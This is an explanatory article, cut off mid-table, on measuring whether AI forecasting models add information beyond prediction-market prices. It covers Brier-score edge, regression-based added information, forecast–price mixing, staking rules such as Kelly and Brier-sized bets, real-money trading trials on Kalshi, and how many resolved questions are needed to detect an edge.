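The price has a Brier score of 0.24. The forecaster has a worse score, 0.2725, mainly because events it called 95% likely happened only 70% of the time. Its edge is −0.0325, so the price is the better source for anyone who can use only one.

But the forecaster did separate likelier events from less likely ones, and the market did not. With only the price, the regression gives all 100 questions a 60% chance, and its log-likelihood is −0.673 per question. With the forecasts added, it maps 0.95 to about 70% and 0.35 to about 50%, and the log-likelihood rises to −0.652, so the forecaster adds 0.021 nats per question. Subtracting 1/200 leaves 0.016. A forecaster with no information would reach 0.021 or more about 4% of the time, so 100 questions are barely enough to detect a contribution of this size.

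A system that copies market prices adds exactly zero information, because the regression already includes those prices. A system that multiplies the log-odds of every price by the same factor also adds zero, because the price-only regression can already make that adjustment through b. A forecaster who had only noticed that all of a market's favourites were slightly underpriced could therefore have a positive edge without adding information.

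Letting the regression reinterpret forecasts also has drawbacks. It removes the penalty for consistent overconfidence, so a system can add information and still be dangerous to rely on directly. It also removes the penalty for being consistently wrong. If the forecaster in the example had swapped its two answers, saying 0.35 for the likelier group and 0.95 for the other, it would still add 0.021 nats, because c would become negative. An evaluator should check the sign of c and report a proper score alongside the added information.

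### What language models and superforecasters added

Vaticinus Research applied the measure to its 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. After the correction, the language models in the benchmark's regular test set added an average of 0.0012 nats per forecast, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about a tenth of a percent. The average was 0.0046 before the correction, so roughly three-quarters of the apparent contribution came from fitting noise.

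Newer models did no better. Corrected added information fell by 0.004 nats a year, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to −0.002. The correction affects this trend because recent rounds have only about 40 to 100 resolved market questions, compared with around 250 in early rounds, and the uncorrected figures overstate the newer models' added information. As a check, Vaticinus Research fitted the regressions on half of the questions from July 2024 and tested them on the other half, a method that needs no correction. The models' contribution was again close to zero, at −0.001.

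The same data include 46 pairs of model configurations that differ only in whether the prompt contained the price. Including the price brought forecasts closer to the market and improved the Brier score in all 17 model families. Added information was 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. The forecasts made without the price contained almost no independent insight, so including it did not crowd any out.

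The 23 superforecasters who had answered at least 20 market questions in July 2024 added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much as the models. On the 56 questions that at least one of them had answered, the superforecasters added 0.084 and the models −0.003, so easier questions do not explain the difference. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the data are consistent with a very small human advantage or a very large one.

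The human figure may also be too high. Each superforecaster answered about 28 questions on average. A regression with two inputs can badly overfit that few outcomes, and the 1/(2N) correction is an approximation for large samples. Vaticinus Research acknowledges that there are too few questions to test the human result on held-out data. A single regression on all 23 people's forecasts still gave 0.08 nats, so overfitting is unlikely to account for most of the human figure.

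The age of the price also matters. Vaticinus Research puts the market's Brier score on the 56 questions at 0.131. Dominus, using the price on the day forecasts were due, found 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. One extra question cannot explain the gap, so Vaticinus Research probably used the older price that forecasters were shown. The superforecasters could read news published after that price, while a model without search could not. Some of their 0.09 nats may therefore come from fresher news rather than better judgement.

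There are other reasons not to generalise from the comparison. ForecastBench has released human forecasts for only one round. Vaticinus Research describes the markets as liquid, and a thinly traded market might leave more for a model to add. The researchers also develop forecasting systems, so they have an interest in showing that standard models are not enough. However, their data are public and others can repeat the analysis.

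Nearly all the models in the main result worked without research tools. Outside teams' systems, many of which could search, averaged 0.0040 nats. This could mean that research adds information while using a larger model does not, but the average falls to almost zero without the best of the 13 rounds. Some of these systems also query the live web, which makes their results harder to check for leaked answers.

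Added information is much too noisy for ranking individual systems. To test this, Vaticinus Research split each round's questions randomly into halves, ranked the systems on each half and compared the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score and 0.09 for added information. The formula for the correction helps explain the low correlation for added information. It implies that the measure has a standard deviation of about √2/(2N) for a system with nothing to add. With 250 questions, that is 0.0028 nats, more than twice the models' average contribution. Agreement would also be low if the models really were all close to zero, since there would be no true order to find. The measure is useful for groups of systems with thousands of forecasts between them, or for one system with a very large number of questions.

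### Why the coefficient on the forecast is a poor substitute

Economists have long used the coefficient c to test whether one forecast contains information that another lacks. If c is clearly above zero, the forecast helps to predict outcomes even when the price is known. The size of c also depends on how far the forecaster's predictions are from the price, so a larger c doesn't necessarily mean more information.

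In the 100-question example, c is 0.24. Suppose the forecaster moves every answer halfway to the price in log-odds, giving 0.84 and 0.47 instead of 0.95 and 0.35. The answers still separate the questions into the same two groups, so the regression can recover probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50, and the forecaster still adds 0.021 nats. But the answers are now half as far apart in log-odds, so c has to double to 0.48 to produce the same probabilities. A ranking by c would therefore place the forecaster higher just for moving its answers toward the price.

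When a forecast follows the price closely, the regression also has difficulty separating their effects. Small changes in the data can then shift weight from one coefficient to the other while the predictions barely change. In the 46 pairs of configurations, showing models the price lowered c by a median of 0.19, but added information did not fall, so the drop in c is clearly not evidence of lost information. Vaticinus Research attributes the drop to the increased overlap between forecast and price. That overlap was still mild by the usual standards of regression, so it may not be the whole explanation.

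In the regression on all the superforecasters' answers, c was 0.62 and the price's coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The superforecasters had seen the price, so their forecasts already included its information, and the result does not mean that the price was worthless.

c is also unstable. Only 18% of the configurations in the July 2024 round had a coefficient distinguishable from zero, and the correlation between the two halves' rankings averaged 0.22 over all 25 rounds. That is higher than the correlation for added information but still far too low for a leaderboard.

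### Mixing a system with the market

A more practical test is to average the forecast with the price and check whether the mixture beats the price alone. Give the forecast a weight w and the price the remaining 1 − w. The Brier score of the mixture is then

w × (forecaster's Brier score) + (1 − w) × (price's Brier score) − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the price. The last term is the benefit of combining two sources that disagree. It follows that some mixture beats the price whenever the forecaster's Brier score is worse than the price's by less than D. The best weight is

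w = (D + edge) ÷ 2D

In the 100-question example, D is 0.0925 and the edge is −0.0325, so the best weight is 0.32. The mixture scores 0.230, better than the price's 0.240, even though the forecaster alone scores 0.2725.

The formula also separates a copier from an independent forecaster when both have the same Brier score as the price. The copier has D = 0, so mixing its forecasts with the price changes nothing. If the independent forecaster typically differs from the price by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04, and an equal mixture improves the Brier score by 0.01.

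*AIA Forecaster* reports the best-known test of this kind. Bridgewater's researchers collected 322 busy markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They made forecasts at five dates in the life of each one, giving 1,610 questions. The system runs ten searching agents on every question, has a supervising agent investigate their disagreements, and then pushes the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to be too cautious. The researchers chose the weights that gave the mixture the best Brier score, and scored each question with weights fitted on the others:

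| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Mixture | Weight on the system (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the busy markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. This was possible because the system differed widely from the price while being only slightly less accurate. By the formula, a best weight of 0.33 and an edge of −0.015 imply that D was about 0.045, so the system typically differed from the price by 21 percentage points.

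On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price to the system's forecasts made them slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the price added no information beyond the forecasts. But the version that scored 0.075 had seen the price, so its forecasts already reflected it.

The result on busy markets is the best evidence so far that an AI system can add information to a well-traded price. However, the five questions from each market share one outcome, so the evidence is closer to 322 observations than to 1,610. If the interval for the weight treats all 1,610 questions as independent, it is too narrow.

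The test was also retrospective, so leaked outcomes could look like added information. Tao and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by repeating their searches after the questions had settled, with filters that should have removed newer pages. One search provider's results effectively revealed the answer on 92% of questions, and a model reading them had a Brier score of 0.080. It scored 0.224 on results saved from another provider while the questions were still open. Bridgewater's researchers estimate that only about 1.65% of their own search results leaked anything. When they removed the suspicious cases from ForecastBench questions, the score changed by less than 1%. Mixing improved the score by about 4%, so leakage on that scale would probably not explain the improvement, although they ran this check on different questions.

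Forecasting live markets rules out leaks. In August 2025 Bridgewater's researchers ran the system on open markets without showing it the price. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the month, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell them apart. For 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the researchers scored the system against the current price instead of the outcome and treated closeness as a sign of quality. That test doesn't measure added information, because a system that simply copied the price would get a perfect score.

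Tao and colleagues got the opposite result. Even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone. Their models were further behind the market than Bridgewater's system was. GPT-5.6 Terra trailed by 0.041, so mixing its forecasts with the price could help only if they were typically more than 20 points away from it. The set-ups also differed. More than half of the forecasts in Tao and colleagues' data were on standard sports bets, and their models read a fixed set of search results instead of deciding what to look up next.

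Tao and colleagues found that in the cases where models were furthest behind, public information the models had not seen accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. On one question about a new album, every search provider returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance that the album would sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000. Traders had apparently been following sales data that the search engines did not index, and a system that reads only search results can add little to a price based on such data.

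A language model may have more to add in narrow markets where the relevant evidence is text. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied "mention markets", where traders bet on whether someone will say a particular word, for example on a company's earnings call. Combining the market's probability with a language model's forecast predicted the outcomes better. The model's prompt included the market's probability, with instructions to evaluate it as a starting point, and the model helped most when that probability was near 50%. This was also a test on past data. In small markets, an evaluator should check how recently anyone traded before crediting the model with insight, because almost any sensible forecast adds information to an out-of-date price.

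## Scoring by betting returns

Betting returns measure, in money, the value of a forecaster's disagreements with the crowd. But they also depend on the rule that sets the stake on each question, so the same forecasts can make money under one rule and lose it under another.

### Turning a forecast into a bet

A betting rule has to settle which contract to buy, at what price, how much to spend and when to sell. Prophet Arena's rule, from Yang and colleagues, spends one dollar on every question and holds the contracts until the question resolves. It buys Yes if

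p ÷ (price of Yes) ≥ (1 − p) ÷ (price of No)

and No otherwise. Each ratio is the amount the forecaster expects to get back per dollar spent on that contract. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, Yes was on offer at 32 cents and No at 72 cents. A system that forecasts 0.35 expects to get back $1.09 per dollar from Yes and $0.90 from No. The rule buys it 3.125 Yes contracts, which pay $3.125 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A system that forecasts 0.30 expects 94 cents from Yes and 97 cents from No. By its own estimate both bets lose money, but the rule still buys No.

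These are the results for five models on the events, mostly in sports, that had resolved by October 2025. A return of 1 is break-even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per dollar (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 (± 0.042) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.864 (± 0.052) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 (± 0.101) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 (± 0.053) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 (± 0.040) |
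| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 (± 0.043) |

GPT-5 ranked first of the five models on both Brier score and return, but did not break even. Grok-4 ranked second on Brier score and fourth on return, though chance could explain the drop because the intervals for the top four models overlap. Yang and colleagues write that the leading models consistently earned more than the market baseline, but in their table Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less.

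The market baseline is also an odd standard for returns. A forecaster that repeats the rescaled price has equal ratios for Yes and No, and the rule breaks ties in favour of Yes. The last row is therefore roughly the return from buying Yes on everything, compared with a return of 1 from keeping the dollar.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models to predict official economic figures, for which Polymarket sells a contract on each range of possible values. Every hour until the figure comes out, it bets a dollar on the range that contains the model's latest estimate. The paper argues that this rewards a model for beating the crowd, since a correct answer that the crowd expected pays little. But a model can pick the most likely range and still lose money on average. If that range has a 50% chance and trades at 60 cents, each dollar bet returns an average of 83 cents. The hourly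 bets on one figure also all depend on the same outcome, so they amount to only one test of the model.

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulation closer to real trading. The simulation uses all the offers in Kalshi's order book to work out how many contracts are available at each price, and skips disagreements too small to be worth trading.

### How equal stakes can lose money for an accurate forecaster

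A dollar buys two contracts at 50 cents and twenty at 5 cents. Under a one-dollar rule, small mistakes about unlikely events can therefore cost more than a large insight earns. Suppose a system answers one question about a close contest and three about longshots:

| | Close contest | Each longshot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Forecast | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| True chance | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Expected edge | +0.0900 | −0.0012 |
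| Expected profit from a $1 bet | +60 cents | −40 cents |
| Expected profit from buying 2 × (forecast − price) contracts | +18 cents | −0.08 cents |

The system's average edge is +0.022, which would be excellent on a real benchmark, but the one-dollar rule loses 60 cents on $4 spent. The rule in the last row, which buys more contracts where the forecast is further from the price, makes about 18 cents on 31 cents spent.

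Real forecasts have this problem because many market questions are priced near zero, and a cautious system that never forecasts a probability below 2% or 3% will buy longshots on many of them.

### What a bet sized by the Brier score earns

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching way to size bets, with a profit of

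profit = score gap + distance between forecast and price − trading costs

The score gap is the forecaster's score minus the price's, with higher scores better. For the Brier score it is the edge, and the matching bet on a yes-or-no question is the one in the last row of the table: buy 2(p − b) Yes contracts, or No contracts if that number is negative. With b for the price and x for the outcome, as before, ordinary algebra gives

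2(p − b)(x − b) = [(b − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − b)²

The left side is the number of contracts times the profit on each. The square brackets contain the edge, and the last term is the distance. The two sides are equal for every outcome, not just on average, so an evaluator can split any realised profit this way.

In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the forecast is 0.9, the price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6. They add up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every term and the size of the bet:

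- score gap: 2 × (0.1² − 0.3²) = −0.16
- distance: 2 × 0.4² = +0.32
- expected profit before costs: +0.16

The bet is 1.6 Yes contracts, which together cost 80 cents and pay 96 cents on average. The forecaster makes an average of 20% on the money staked, even though it is much less accurate than the price.

This is possible because a bet only has to be on the correct side of the price to make money on average. For a positive edge, the true chance must be above 0.7, the midpoint between the forecast and the price. If the true chance is between 0.5 and 0.7, the forecast is too high to beat the price on Brier score, but the forecaster still buys the underpriced contract.

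Over many questions, the average profit before costs is the edge plus D, the mean squared difference between forecast and price. This sum is also the numerator in the formula for the best weight when mixing a forecast with the price, w = (D + edge) ÷ 2D. So Brier-sized bets make money on average before costs exactly when giving the forecast some weight would improve on the price alone. Bridgewater's system, which was slightly less accurate than busy markets but often far from their prices, would have made money before costs with such bets. Their returns are therefore closer to measuring added information than edge.

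The distance term also rewards exaggeration. In the example, a forecaster who reports the true chance of 0.6 earns 0.04 on average, one who says 0.9 earns 0.16, and one who says 1 earns 0.20. Total profit is therefore not a proper score, even though the bets are sized using the Brier score, which is proper. Dividing profit by the amount staked stops a system from gaining by exaggerating on every question, but it could still raise its return by repeating the market price on all but its most promising questions.

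A suitable automated market maker removes the bonus. In the design that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 2000s, a trader buys until the price equals their forecast. The price rises as they buy, which adds a cost exactly equal to the distance term, so their profit equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead, so someone making small bets can buy at close to the quoted price and keep the bonus.

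### Kelly betting

Many traders size bets with the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. It maximises the long-run growth of a bankroll if the forecaster's probability is correct. When p is above the price, the fraction of the bankroll to spend on Yes is

(p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose the forecast is 0.9, the price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.72. The forecaster's expected edge over the market is +0.016. The Kelly rule sets the stake at 80% of the bankroll, so a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. After 72 wins and 28 losses, about 6 cents is left of each starting dollar. The forecaster was right to buy Yes, but overconfidence made the stakes far too large. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount would have grown the bankroll by about 7% per bet.

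With more than two outcomes, Kelly can lose money for an accurate forecaster even on average. Gu and colleagues give an example with three. In this case Kelly divides each dollar between the outcomes in proportion to the forecast:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Contracts per dollar | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 | $0.08 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 | $0.32 |
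| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4 | $0.32 |

The forecast is closer to the truth than the prices are (total squared distances of 0.92 and 0.98), but the Kelly bet returns only 72 cents on the dollar. The costly mistake is on C, which the market underpriced at 0.10 and the forecaster rated even lower, at 0.04. That difference is small in probability, but it is a 60% cut, and Kelly stakes depend on ratios, so the bet holds very little of the contract that was worth most. The Brier-sized bet makes a profit of 0.14 from the same forecast. Gu and colleagues prove that any rule that differs in substance from the matching bet will lose money on average in some case where the forecaster is more accurate than the price.

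### Simulated returns of 2026 models

Gu and colleagues tested these rules on 94,453 forecasts from 18 entries, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. Each entry had forecasts on at least 600 resolved events from Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets would not move them. These are six of the entries, with Brier-sized bets; letters mark different prompts:

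| Entry | Average score gap over the market (95% interval) | Return from score gap | Return from distance | Total return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 (+0.0014 to +0.0136) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% (+27.4 to +50.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 (+0.0008 to +0.0073) | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% (+16.7 to +42.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 (+0.0003 to +0.0067) | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% (+14.4 to +41.4) |
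| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 (−0.0129 to +0.0009) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% (+2.3 to +33.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 (−0.0258 to −0.0159) | −65.0% | +64.8% | −0.2% (−7.8 to +7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 (−0.0410 to −0.0268) | −52.4% | +45.6% | −6.8% (−13.2 to −0.1) |

The top three beat the market on Brier score with intervals above zero, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with another prompt. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average among 18 entries, so this is fairly strong evidence that some 2026 models can improve on market prices. The improvements are small, and even the best entry fell short of the 0.01 to 0.03 edge that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect over a well-calibrated market.

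GPT-5.5 (B) made money despite a worse Brier score than the market's, as in the example with a forecast of 0.9. The same model lost 0.2% with a different prompt. For all the entries that beat the market, distance contributed more to the return than accuracy did.

Returns depended as much on the staking rule as on the model. With an equal-sized bet on every market, Gemini's return would have been about 9% instead of 39%, and Claude Fable 5's about 2% instead of 29%. Many entries lost their entire bankroll under full Kelly betting. When Gu and colleagues sized bets by the log score instead of the Brier score, GPT-5.6 Sol moved ahead of Claude Fable 5, though the difference is within noise under either rule.

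Some of the largest simulated gains came from bets at prices a trader might not have been able to get. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, while a No contract was available for 5 cents. Gemini 3 put the chance at 22%, partly because Kalshi's prices implied that more than three inches was more likely than more than two, which is impossible. The rain didn't exceed two inches, and the bet on No returned 1,900%. A price inconsistent with a related one is probably out of date, and there may have been only a few contracts for sale at 5 cents. One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that good forecasting makes money on its exchange. The betting data are public, so others can check the calculations.

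A newer simulation had less encouraging results. In Tao and colleagues' November 2026 study, four models that had not seen the market price made between 214 and 278 trades each. They lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar if they held their contracts to the end, with intervals of roughly 25 cents either way, and 11 to 14 cents if they sold at the next price the benchmark recorded. Claude Sonnet 5 had the worst Brier score of the four but the smallest loss when holding to the end, at 3.7%. It gained 25.9% in Gu and colleagues' data, but the two studies used different questions and betting rules. Prophet Arena, whose methods Gu and colleagues built on, also shows its models the price.

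### Trials with real money

Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the model made new forecasts, and a separate program moved the account towards the Brier-sized bet. The program placed 396 orders, of which 236 found a seller. Fees came to $26.31, and the account ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

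One of the best trades concerned the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The government had announced a large release of oil, and traders expected the next official figure to fall below 415 million barrels. The model took into account that the weekly report measures stocks at 7 a.m. on Fridays and that the first contracts for the release had been awarded only that Friday. The program bought 81 Yes contracts at 12 cents each and sold them the next day at 87 cents. This market and one on presidential executive orders together produced about 40% of the pilot's profit. Gu and colleagues rightly present the pilot as a test of whether their method can survive fees, spreads and unfilled orders, not as proof of lasting profits.

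A longer trial went badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes each model could search the web, choose bets and decide how much to stake, up to 15% of its account per market. All six lost money:

| Model | Trades | Profitable share of positions held to the end | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
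| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 30% in Prediction Arena and gained 80% in Gu and colleagues' pilot. The two trials covered different dates and markets, and the model supplied only probabilities in the pilot but also managed the money in Prediction Arena. The models in Prediction Arena closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, usually at a loss, and paid the gap between buying and selling prices each time.

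Timing also had a large effect. Grok 4.20 would have finished 15.5% up if the trial had ended on 6 February. Five days later, several related positions settled against it at once and it lost 9% of its account in an afternoon. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to skill rather than luck, but one account per model, with so many related bets, is weak evidence for that. Between 71% and 97% of the settled positions were in weather markets, so the ranking is little evidence of how well the models forecast politics or economics.

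All six models lost money on Kalshi. For the last four weeks they also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market on the exchange, and lost only 1.1% on average. They traded much less on Polymarket, and one model made no trades there.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a start-up founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The article suggests that much of such a profit comes from speed and diligence, because a program can check hundreds of markets a week for mistakes while a person may need hours for each. That would let a program earn far more than an equally accurate human forecaster. The founder said the result could not be repeated because the AI had already taken most of the easy money. The claim is hard to assess without trading records, and people whose programs lost money are less likely to report it.

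Large trials in other markets found little skill. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 AI agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for three weeks, along with a successor system. Neither the agents nor the successor showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents on stocks. None had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain, and a simple trend-following rule made more than any of them.

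### Whether to rank systems by returns

The best argument for returns is that they include costs that edge ignores. Kalshi's fee, as *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) gives it, is

fee = 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price), rounded up

The fee is 1.75 cents for a contract at 50 cents. If the spread is 4 cents, the buyer also pays 2 cents more than the mid-price, for a total cost of nearly 4 cents. A system that correctly forecasts 53% when the mid-price is 50 cents has an edge of 3 cents, which is too small to make a profit. For a contract at 10 cents, the fee falls to 0.63 cents but rises from 3.5% to 6.3% of the stake.

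Returns can also show that an edge exists only where there is little money to be made. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether a trader who believed published election models could have profited by trading on Kalshi. No model made money in the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. One model clearly made money in individual House districts, where the contracts were six days old and accounted for less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election markets.

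The same paper shows that a high return can be misleading. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national presidential result, but all of those bets depended on one election. On PredictIt, another exchange, fees and limits on bet sizes kept some contracts below their full value of $1, so a forecaster could profit from them without any forecasting skill.

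The main argument against returns is that they mix forecasting with staking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, demonstrate this by applying five betting rules to the same stored forecasts from a Polymarket account:

| Betting rule | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same total, with stakes proportional to the disagreement | 58 | −55.5% |
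| $10 where the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 after filtering out stale prices, thin markets and low confidence | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same filters, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, much worse than answering 0.5 every time. Wang and colleagues designed the winning rule, the sample is small, and they valued some unresolved bets at current prices, so the positive return is weak evidence that their rule is good. It is much better evidence that a poor forecaster can earn a positive return. Staking in proportion to disagreement did worst here and best in Gu and colleagues' study, which makes sense because a weak forecaster's largest disagreements with the market tend to be its largest mistakes.

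Simulated returns also may not carry over to a live account. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes a program that copied successful Polymarket traders in October 2026. A simulated account that accounted for fees and available offers gained about $44 over 283 purchases, while a live account lost about $3 over 20. The live account made too few purchases to show how much of the difference was due to execution.

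An evaluator who wants to measure forecasting should rank systems by edge and report returns alongside it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting proper scores, returns, trading costs and passive baselines separately. In a prediction market, suitable baselines are making no bets, always buying No and always buying the favourite, because the last two can profit from traders' known biases without any research. A system can also profit from price patterns without forecasting events. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) therefore includes a rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average, and this rule remained competitive in volatile markets after fees.

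Every system should use the same staking rule, chosen before the forecasts come in, and pay the actual asking price and fees. Limiting each stake based on how many contracts are on offer prevents a stale quote, like the one for rain in Dallas, from producing most of the profit. Publishing the return without the few best and worst trades, as Gu and colleagues did, shows readers how much the result depends on luck in those trades.

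## How many resolved questions it takes to show an edge

Most edges reported so far are below 0.02, and luck on a single question can easily move a score by 0.15. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions are needed to distinguish an edge that small from luck.

### The luck in one question

Suppose the price is 0.35 and a forecaster says 0.50. If the event happens, the edge on that question is 0.65² − 0.50² = +0.1725. If it doesn't, the edge is 0.35² − 0.50² = −0.1275. The two results are 0.30 apart, which is twice the gap between the forecast and the price. The same holds for any question, because the edge can be rewritten as

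edge on one question = (b² − p²) + 2(p − b)x

The mean is (b − q)² − (p − q)², as before, where q is the true chance. Only the outcome x is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so the edge on one question has

variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

If the true chance in the example is 0.50, the mean is 0.0225 and the standard deviation is 0.15, nearly seven times as large.

A forecaster that copies the price scores exactly zero on every question, so the mean and variance of its score are both zero, no matter how many questions resolve. If it copies the price with random errors, its average score per question falls below zero by the variance of those errors, however accurate the price is. Errors of about 5 percentage points lower its average score by 0.0025.

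If a forecaster is exactly right, its mean edge is the square of its distance from the price. Halving that distance divides the mean by four but the standard deviation only by two, so small edges are much harder to detect than large ones.

### From noise to a number of questions

Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average edge is the square root of the average variance divided by N. A test at 5% one-sided significance counts an edge as real if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, a level that a forecaster with no edge would reach 5% of the time. Evaluators usually also want 80% power, meaning that a forecaster with a real edge passes the test 80% of the time. For that, the true edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.487 in all. Squaring 2.487 gives 6.18, so

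N = 6.18 × average variance ÷ edge²

When the true chance is 0.5, a forecaster who is right needs about 275 questions to show an edge if their forecasts differ from the price by 0.15, and about 2,470 if they differ by 0.05. A two-sided test, which would also detect a negative edge, needs 27% more questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate sample sizes for Foresight Arena with the same formula. They assume independent questions, a true chance of 0.5 and forecasts that always differ from the price by 0.15. Their figures are in the second column, and the third applies the formula to a forecaster who is exactly right:

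| True edge | Questions needed if forecasts differ from the price by 0.15 | Questions needed if forecasts are exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 155 | 206 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions in the second column but only doubles it in the third. The third column grows more slowly because a forecaster who is exactly right and has a smaller edge must also be closer to the price, which reduces the noise. Real systems are more like the second column, or worse, because much of their disagreement with the price is error. Bridgewater's system typically differed from busy markets by about 21 points. A system that differed that much and had an edge of 0.01 would need about 2,800 questions.

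Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 140 predictions before drawing any conclusion about rankings. By their formula, 140 predictions give 80% power only for edges above 0.03, the largest edge they expect over a well-calibrated market.

Small evaluations also exaggerate the edges they detect. With 350 questions and forecasts 0.15 from the price, the standard error is 0.008, so only an average edge above 0.013 is significant. If a system's true edge is 0.005, any significant estimate will be at least 2.6 times that size.

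Questions on which a system repeats the market price count towards N without adding evidence. If a system does this on half the questions, its average edge halves and it needs twice as many questions in total to show an edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions where the system meaningfully disagrees with the market. Dropping exact copies would raise the average edge but not its statistical significance, because the total edge and the noise in that total stay the same.

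The formula requires the true chance, which nobody knows. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gets around this by noting that 4q(1 − q) is never more than 1. The standard error is therefore at most

√(D ÷ N)

where D is again the mean squared difference between forecast and price. An evaluator can compute this limit on the day the forecasts come in, before any question resolves. With 100 questions and typical differences of 0.1, it is 0.01, so an edge should exceed about 0.02 before anyone takes it seriously.

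MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's tournament on the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches. The runner-up simply submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds, so the margin was in effect an edge over the crowd. MacKay concludes that he was probably lucky.

Simulations give similar results. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, tested a forecaster who knew every true probability against others who made random errors. A forecaster whose errors averaged 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time.

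### Foresight Arena's simulated tournament

In each round of Foresight Arena, AI agents forecast about seven actively traded Polymarket questions. Each agent posts an encoded fingerprint of its forecasts to a blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. This prevents other agents from copying the forecasts in time, and any forecasts changed later wouldn't match the fingerprint. The forecasts are compared with Polymarket's mid-price at the deadline. Fifty rounds would give about 350 forecasts per agent.

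The May 2026 version of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper leaves live results to a future revision. Its leaderboard comes from a computer simulation of 50 such rounds, with the names of real models as labels. Three of the simulated agents forecast the true probability with some error, while those labelled Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7 repeat the market price with some error:

| Label of simulated agent | Edge (± standard error) | Part from sharper sorting of outcomes | Part from better calibration |
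|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 ± 0.0036 | +0.0072 | −0.0028 |
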